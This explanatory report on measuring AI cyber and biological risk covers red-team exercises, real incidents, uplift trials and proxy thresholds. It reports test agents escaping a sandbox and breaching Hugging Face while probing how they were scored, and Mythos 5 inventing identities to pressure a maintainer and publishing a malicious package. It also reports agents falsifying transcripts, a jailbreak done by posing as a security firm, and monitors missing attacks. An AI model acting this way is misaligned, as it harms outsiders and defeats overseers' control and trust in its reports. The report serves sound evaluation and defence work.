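An exercise with human attackers shows how much real defenders vary. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time using similar methods, and published the results in August 2026. It compromised both organisations, and one of them detected nothing (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026).

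The first organisation, which provides government services, did not detect the attack. It had several security teams and endpoint tools but no shared view of the network. Thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the real alerts, hid the real ones. Analysts had limited authority to act, and they dismissed one genuine alert because they could not work out who owned the affected system. CISA's team also got into cloud services and read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack.

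The second organisation, a water utility, detected the first malicious files as each one ran and isolated the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. CISA then arranged for its team to access an ordinary machine so the exercise could continue. From there the team found many of the same weaknesses, including passwords stored in readable form, and eventually gained control of the central system that manages the network's accounts. They also reached a machine at the edge of the industrial network. That machine blocked outgoing internet connections, so they could not control it remotely, and they did not enter the industrial systems.

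CISA compromised both organisations, but the second only with a foothold that the exercise supplied. The organisations differed mainly in their people and procedures. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports the same contrast, though a sample of one organisation from each sector is too small to show which sector is better defended.

### Whether undefended ranges exaggerate the danger

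Critics of tests without defenders can cite the water utility, which removed intruders within minutes, while even the fastest Zero Energy run took more than five hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the utility caught the attackers as they entered, whereas the Astra models began with access to internal services. Even so, a success rate from an undefended range would probably be of very little use in estimating this utility's chance of surviving an attack from outside.

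The usual reply is that many real networks are poorly defended and attackers can choose their targets. The exercise at the government organisation supports the first point, since the organisation had security teams and tools but responded no better than an undefended range would have. Sperisen and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled attackers will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

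An attacker's ability to choose targets can matter more than the average level of defence. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against the worst-defended tenth of networks and 1% of the time against the rest. Its success rate against a randomly chosen network would be 6.9%, so at $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $2,400 in computing. An attacker who could identify the weak networks would pay only $280 per success. For that attacker, the result from an undefended test range could be close to accurate, even though it would greatly overstate the danger to most networks.

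Weak networks may be difficult to pick out. An outsider can sometimes see that a system lacks a patch, but not whether the security team has the authority to disconnect a machine at night. Someone who saw the government organisation's list of security products might have expected it to detect an attack. Attackers who can't tell which networks are weak have to try many, which takes more work and gives defenders more chances to learn from failed attempts.

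AI may also help defenders, and tests of attack alone don't measure this. AISI found and fixed several real problems in its own systems during its two-week search with AI models. But organisations benefit only if they act on what they find, and those with the weakest security may be the least able to.

The objection is stronger for an attacker who needs to enter one well-monitored network than for criminals who will attack anyone. Constantin reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience. That seems proportionate, because a reassessment costs little compared with a serious attack, and many organisations don't know which of CISA's two examples they resemble.

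The answer could change what the hospital in the earlier example should do. The hospital assumed that its staff would miss a quarter of intrusions, which gave an attack a 2% chance of success. If they missed every one, as the government organisation did, the chance would be 8%. That would justify even the £1 million cost of cutting off remote access, if no cheaper protection were available. The hospital could find out which figure is closer to the truth by staging its own exercise.

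## What tests and attacks on real systems show

Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations in several documented cases. Spies directed one of these campaigns. In the others, agents taking a cyber test went beyond it. Because the targets were not designed for a model to attack, these cases offer a check on predictions based on cyber ranges. However, the conditions were not controlled, and investigators had to reconstruct them afterwards.

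### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It ran both without the classifiers, instructions and automatic reviews that protect its public products. The models worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service.

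Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the breach to one of its models on 20 July.

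METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence on the scale of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, did much of the reading. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

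The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. They already had a way to produce the strings that would count as success, but they wrongly believed that the software would check how they had obtained them. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that were trying to find out how they were scored.

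According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Some of the attack's preconditions would be hard for a criminal to meet. The public had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some agents also had reasoning budgets far above those in OpenAI's products. Other preconditions were easy to meet. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left on public pages.

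A test of a single agent can't measure what that agent would achieve with the discoveries of hundreds of others. During the attack, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another read protected data with a credential it had found on the message board. Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, and nobody knows whether it could have broken into Hugging Face by itself.

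The case provides less evidence about how well active defenders cope. METR describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so it's unclear how much further the agents would have got if they had kept going.

### Whether the public safeguards would have worked

OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. After the incident, it measured how often models compromised systems outside the scope of their task. With the software and instructions from its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research set-up. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym.

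This evidence makes it much less likely that an ordinary customer's agent would do the same by accident. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If 10,000 agents each had a 1% chance of starting an attack, cutting that to 0.01% would still leave a 63% chance that at least one would start one. That agent could then recruit others, as happened in July.

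Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using a message board to move through its network, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the package service failed, OpenAI took it offline and began closing the routes the agents had used. It restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents built a new message board the next day.

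Anthropic did a similar check on three incidents in which its own models had attacked real systems during cyber tests. The classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and a safeguard that screens its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A report that claims "production safeguards" would have stopped an attack should therefore name each safeguard and give its result.

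None of these checks involved a person trying to get past the safeguards, so they are evidence about accidents. A spy or criminal who chose the target would put much more effort into avoiding detection.

### AISI's incident in the same month

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, using seven models, that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, so the agents did not have to escape from anything to get online. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

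Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the ten runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5. Together the two accounts give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for Sol. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online. The usual confidence interval would therefore make the 21% look more certain than it is. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how often the problem arises.

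The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that stayed within its task in nine independent runs could still have a true rate of leaving it as high as about 28%.

Mistakes in the test also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents did the same things with correct instructions, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

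The incident is better evidence of what agents will attempt than of what they can achieve, since the most serious attempts failed. However, AISI warns that several nearly succeeded, and that alert people rather than a technical barrier stopped them.

Researchers at AISI then studied Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's statement that it thought it was in a test is therefore weak evidence that it would behave differently outside one.

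### Testing without the internet

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it said it was ready to resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and testers must justify allowing it.

An agent tested offline has fewer tools than a real attacker, but an agent with open internet access may attack someone who never agreed to take part. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. CSIS likewise argues that safe tests can't and shouldn't reproduce real targets perfectly, and that testers should instead disclose the limits of their results.

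The loss of realism weakens the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from successes. A model that takes over a network without internet access could presumably do so with it, and both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, but a model that fails offline might have succeeded with one more tool. If working offline lowered the chance of the test revealing a capability from 80% to 60%, the probability that a model has the capability despite failing would rise from 17% to 29%. This uses the earlier formula for failed tests, which starts from even odds.

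Testers can recover some of the realism by installing common tools and documentation in advance, or by allowing connections only to approved sites. AISI says it is building fine-grained network controls for this purpose. An agent limited to approved sites still has no strangers to deceive, though simulated people could partly substitute for them.

The change also means that scores from before and after it can't be compared directly. A new model that scores no higher in November than an older one did in June may be more capable but have been tested with fewer tools. Running the older model again under the new rules would show how much they change its score. Until someone does that, a chart covering both periods should mark where the rules changed.

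### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the best-known deliberate attack, people chose the targets and used a public product with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

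The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People selected the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved the most important steps. They also had to catch Claude's mistakes, because it exaggerated some findings and invented others, including logins that did not work.

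Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested, and complained that the company had not published the technical traces others would need to check its account. The second complaint is hard to answer because Anthropic, which sells the model, was the main source for nearly everything the public knew about the campaign.

Even if the 80 to 90% figure is accurate, it measures the model's share of the work, much like the average number of steps completed on a cyber range. If an attack has ten necessary steps and people do one of them, the model does 90% of the steps but does not complete the attack alone.

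The campaign also shows that models can be useful to a skilled group even when no tested model has completed a range without human help. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones until April 2026, but attackers using a model from 2025 had already broken into real organisations. The attackers could supply judgement where the model lacked it, and they needed only some of their targets to be vulnerable.

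### AISI's search of its own cloud systems

An organisation that attacks its own systems can choose the conditions and record them. AISI did this for *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, using a staging copy of its research platform with the same defences as the real one but no real data. The imagined attacker already had a researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. From there, one model found a way to reach other users' work and data by linking five steps. Its tokens cost less than £150, and those for the whole project less than £1,000.

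The testers had an insider's access, so their result doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get that access. In one of their three methods, they also gave the model the platform's private source code.

The token cost also leaves out people's time. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, and experienced engineers had to sort them because many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit.

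AISI's test compared defences under the same attack, which the accidents mostly don't allow. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, so a company with only that system might have had no warning. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities. AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed, so even this controlled test gives no success rate.

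### What a single case can prove

The cases differ on most of the conditions that affect a result:

| Case | Who chose the target | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The agents | Off | Access to production systems and private data |
| AISI's July incident | The agents | Cyber classifiers off | Most serious attempts failed |
| Espionage campaign | People | On, but attackers got past them | Some of about 30 targets |
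| AISI's cloud search | The owner | Not stated | Access to other users' data in a staging copy |

One confirmed success proves that an attack is possible under the conditions in which it happened. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents' hacking skills work outside simulations, but it doesn't show that the agents could have broken into a typical company. Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gives an attacker more opportunities, and the agents chose it because they thought it held information about their test.

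A collection of such cases doesn't give a success rate either, because nobody sees all the attempts. Let r be the true success rate, a the chance that a success becomes public, and b the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among public cases is:

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and half of the successes but only one in a thousand failures become public. About 91% of the public cases would then be successes, and a reader who took 91% as the success rate for all attacks would overestimate it by a factor of about 45.

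Public cases can also understate how often attacks succeed. Successful spies have good reason to keep quiet, while clumsy attempts are more likely to be detected. If half of all attacks succeed, but only 1% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public, successes would make up about 9% of the public cases. The espionage campaign was discovered because the attackers used accounts that Anthropic could monitor. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would have left no such record with a developer.

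The campaign at least has a known number of targets, 30. If Anthropic had said that the attackers got into three of them, readers could calculate a success rate of 10%. That rate would apply only to one group's chosen targets, attacked with one model in one month.

Real cases are most useful for checking the assumptions behind a test. For example, a range that gives each agent its own network is built on the assumption that agents don't help each other, but the Hugging Face agents did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. A complete test result needs nearly the same details, so readers can compare it directly with an incident report that includes them.

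Early accounts of incidents may also need correcting. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anyone citing an incident should give the date of the account, as they should for a system card.

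### Checking that a test was isolated

Before the break-in, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that its agents had no direct internet access, but this would have left out the package service, which was connected to the outside. Calling a sandbox "isolated" is a claim about every route out of it, including the services it shares with other systems, and testers can easily overlook one.

Testers can also make simple mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error had left its models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were offline. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that a similar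 error on 29 July let OpenAI models attack a real website during a test by Irregular.

Failed isolation can make a test inaccurate as well as dangerous. An agent that finds answers online may score higher than its ability justifies. Agents that share their discoveries aren't making independent attempts, so formulas that assume independence no longer apply. Agents can also spend much of their budget looking for shortcuts and score lower than if they had just done the task.

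Information can leak into a sandbox too. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite measures to prevent this. An agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

Testers can check isolation before a run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, including through any shared services. During the run, they can log every outside connection and stop the test if an unexpected one appears. Network logs are more reliable evidence than the agents' own transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

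Searching records afterwards is a useful backup, but it can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

A report should describe how the testers confirmed that the test environment was isolated. For the invented model Heron 2, it might say, "The agents could reach one package server. Before the runs, testers tried and failed to reach the internet through it, and network logs show no outside connections." If an agent gets out, the report should list that run separately, because getting out doesn't count as solving the task but is a capability result with its own preconditions.

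## What human uplift studies measure

Cyber ranges and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 mainly show what AI agents can do by themselves. Many serious harms, especially biological ones, still need a person to do much of the work, so it also matters how much further that person gets with a model's help. Human uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

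### How an uplift study works

In the strongest studies, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants could choose, the ones who picked AI might be more skilled or motivated, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, though small groups can still differ a lot by chance.

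The comparison group has the resources an ordinary person would already have, mostly the internet. This is now harder to arrange because search engines show AI-written answers above their results, and researchers have to block them. The choice of comparison also affects the measured uplift. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. If four successive models each raised people's success rate by 5 percentage points, comparing each model with its predecessor would show only 5 points of uplift each time, but comparing the last model with the original tools would show 20.

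The participants' skill, their training and the time limit are all preconditions of the result. A model that makes people faster without making them more capable will raise the number who finish within a week, but may not raise the number who would finish eventually. Studies also measure different outcomes, such as completing a task, completing some of its steps or earning a good grade for a written plan.

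Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

Absolute uplift = P(success | with model) − P(success | without model)

Relative uplift = P(success | with model) / P(success | without model)

In this invented example, researchers test the same model on an easy task and a hard one:

| Task | Without model | With model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 times | 2.7 |
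| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 times | 4.1 |

A headline saying that the model quadruples people's chances of success at the hard task would be accurate, but if 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add only 30 successes on the hard one, compared with 200 on the easy one. Those 30 might still matter more if the hard task is the one that could kill people. Reporting the success rates with and without the model for each task lets readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

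Papers often give an odds ratio instead, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio is close to the relative uplift when success is rare and well above it when success is common, so readers who mistake the odds ratio for the relative uplift will overestimate the uplift.

### RAND's two cyber studies

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted security challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

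The trial generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing the chains, so most of the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds.

In a small trial, a gap of 18 percentage points can be hard to tell from chance. With 40 novices in each group, if 30% finished without AI and 48% finished with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. A trial of this size could therefore find "no significant uplift" even if the true effect were large.

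Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. The results also depended on the models' safeguards. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so people with a helpful-only model might have gained more.

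Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Several conditions had changed:

| Condition | Trial with people | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Participants, half of them with a chatbot | An AI agent that ran commands itself |
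| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Operators | Novices and technical users | RAND researchers using simple prompts |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | Yes | No |
| Active defenders | None | None |

Nobody can tell from these studies how much the models and the scaffold each contributed, because both changed together. RAND could find out by running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots.

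The retest also isn't an uplift study, since it had no novices and no comparison group. Given its results, though, large uplift on these challenges is very likely. People almost never finished the harder ones in 2025, and anyone who can install Claude Code could now give it the same simple prompts. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but a chatbot can help with that.

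Neither study shows what a novice could do against a defended target, because the challenges were passive systems. On a monitored network, a novice might not recognise that the agent was setting off alerts or know how to tell it to stop.

### Biology trials on paper and on computers

The early biology trials mostly tested planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial that gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

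According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, and Anthropic was the only one of the seven listed developers to have reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Anthropic's trial for Mythos Preview gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. The grading guide listed 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but it could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other two groups had three.

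Nobody wrote a protocol without critical failures, and the best one had two. A protocol with two critical failures would fail, as would one with six, so the lower average means that fewer failures remained to be fixed. People could fix them only if they could find them, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. The AI data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio. Ten people from outside the sciences did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer coding and design tasks, each either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

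The headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is large on either measure, but ten people did all the written tasks, and another ten might have used the models better or worse.

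On a virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, compared with 22% for experts who had no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI would beat a virologist with a day to work on the problem.

The materials participants start with can affect how much uplift a study measures. On a long virology task, novices did slightly worse with AI (53%) than without it (58%). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and finding that paper may have been where AI would have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

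Only about 10% of the participants with AI gave any sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, whereas half met refusals in RAND's cyber trial. These figures don't show that biological safeguards were weaker, because the tasks and models differed and some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public human uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models without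 safety classifiers as well. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used it.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

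The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for relative uplift ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

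Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one, which is a reason for some caution. But people with AI also had higher completion rates than people without it on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

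Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 pilot with eight people, but the tasks were basic and the internet-only group did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, with novices from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Why written and laboratory results diverge

The computer-based and laboratory trials used similar models from 2025, so newer models can't explain why the computer-based trial found a much larger effect. That trial's effect was larger partly because a model can do most of a written task itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices would often have done better by copying the model's answer. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%.

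In a laboratory, a person has to turn advice into physical work. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions, especially about how to judge by eye whether something looks right.

Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the genetic engineering task, models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Using AI more didn't help with growing cells, the one task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check. An expert might have got more from the same models by asking better questions and rejecting bad answers.

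In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports an average score of 0.45 on a set of difficult biology questions, and 0.81 when it counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a real attacker couldn't tell which answer was right, whereas someone developing a software exploit can test each attempt.

### Biological work as a chain

Uplift on one task does little to help people complete all the tasks if they keep failing at another. AI users in the Active Site trial were about 1.24 times as likely to succeed at growing cells, but most people who could grow cells still failed at a later task. If the tasks were independent and nothing else had changed, this uplift would have raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in 77.

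Small gains on every task would compound into a larger gain for the whole project. Suppose a project needs five tasks, and a novice has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,100. If AI made success at each task 1.42 times as likely, the chance would rise to about 1 in 540, nearly six times as high but still very small. The estimate of 1.4 for a typical task therefore does not apply to a complete project.

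The trial couldn't measure that larger figure, because participants worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. They used materials the researchers had prepared, so an error in one task did not carry over into the next. In a real project, a person might discover a mistake only weeks later and then have to work out which step had gone wrong.

### Proxy tasks and how developers set cut-offs

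Laboratory trials are slow, and nobody can safely or ethically test the harmful task itself. Developers therefore rely mostly on proxy tasks, each chosen because it resembles something that would hold an attacker back. In the biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assumes that a novice's main difficulties would be practical laboratory skills and troubleshooting. Four tests of these skills inform its decision about the High threshold, which concerns meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats:

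| Test | What it stands in for | Cut-off | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | Working out why an experiment failed | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% |
| Errors in published protocols | Correcting well-known procedures | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | Know-how that people rarely write down | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.3% |
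| Errors in unpublished protocols | Correcting procedures the model can't look up | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% |

OpenAI placed Astra above the cut-off on three of the four tests after counting refusals as correct answers. It is considering retiring two of those three, the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models may now be close to the highest scores the tests can usefully measure.

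The cut-offs are less precise than they look. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-highest score, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved it noticeably. Developers also choose different cut-offs for the same test. Anthropic uses the average expert score on the virology questions, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, so a model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's cut-off but below OpenAI's.

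A score above these lines also doesn't show that a novice would succeed with the model's help. The Active Site trial is a good reason for doubt, since models that did very well on written biology tests gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. OpenAI calls its High classification precautionary and accepts that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change it. This approach seems right, because missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than inconveniencing some biologists with unnecessary ones.

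The Critical threshold concerns a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process on its own. OpenAI's four tests for it all involve predicting experimental results. Two of them, on proteins and virus–host interactions, were described earlier. In the third, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble, and Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. In the fourth, it predicts which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host. Lower scores are better on this test, and Astra scored 13.13 against a cut-off of 9.40. Because Astra missed all four cut-offs, OpenAI kept it at High.

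This decision needs stronger evidence than the one for High, because OpenAI is using low scores to rule something out. Low scores can do that only if an attacker would need the tested skill and couldn't get it elsewhere, for instance from specialised biology software. OpenAI gave the model some of that software in the mutation test, which makes the low score more convincing. It also argues that one of its protein tasks is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably couldn't do the harder task.

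The cut-offs are the weaker part of the case. OpenAI says three of the four were difficult to set, and it based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. No study shows that a model scoring 0.55 on a protein test would be harmless and one scoring 0.65 dangerous. Given the harm a mistake could cause, it would make sense to set provisional Critical cut-offs somewhat below the level at which experts expect a model to become useful to an attacker.

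A proxy can also stop tracking what it was meant to measure. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test because its scores came from other AI models, with no laboratory check. A model could raise its score by learning the scoring models' mistakes.

### Simulated laboratory work in the GPT-6.2 tests

In November 2026 OpenAI added a test that joins many laboratory steps together. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks of simulated work with three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with nobody steering it once a run had started.

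This test is closer to a complete project than a set of questions is, but it assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility. The difficulties that stopped most novices in the Active Site trial were largely physical, and a simulation can include only the ones its designers thought of. The results would apply best to someone who already controls an automated laboratory, who would probably also have trained staff. OpenAI has not yet set a cut-off for the test.

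AI models can already direct some laboratory equipment. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes GPT-5 running benign protein-production experiments at the biotechnology company Ginkgo. People still prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. A report on automated laboratory work should list manual tasks like these, because they determine how many people an attacker would need and with what skills.

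OpenAI tested the model's creative ability separately by asking two experts in pandemic science to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, and judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. The test was not designed to show what an expert could get from the model with more detailed prompts.

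### Steps that the studies leave out

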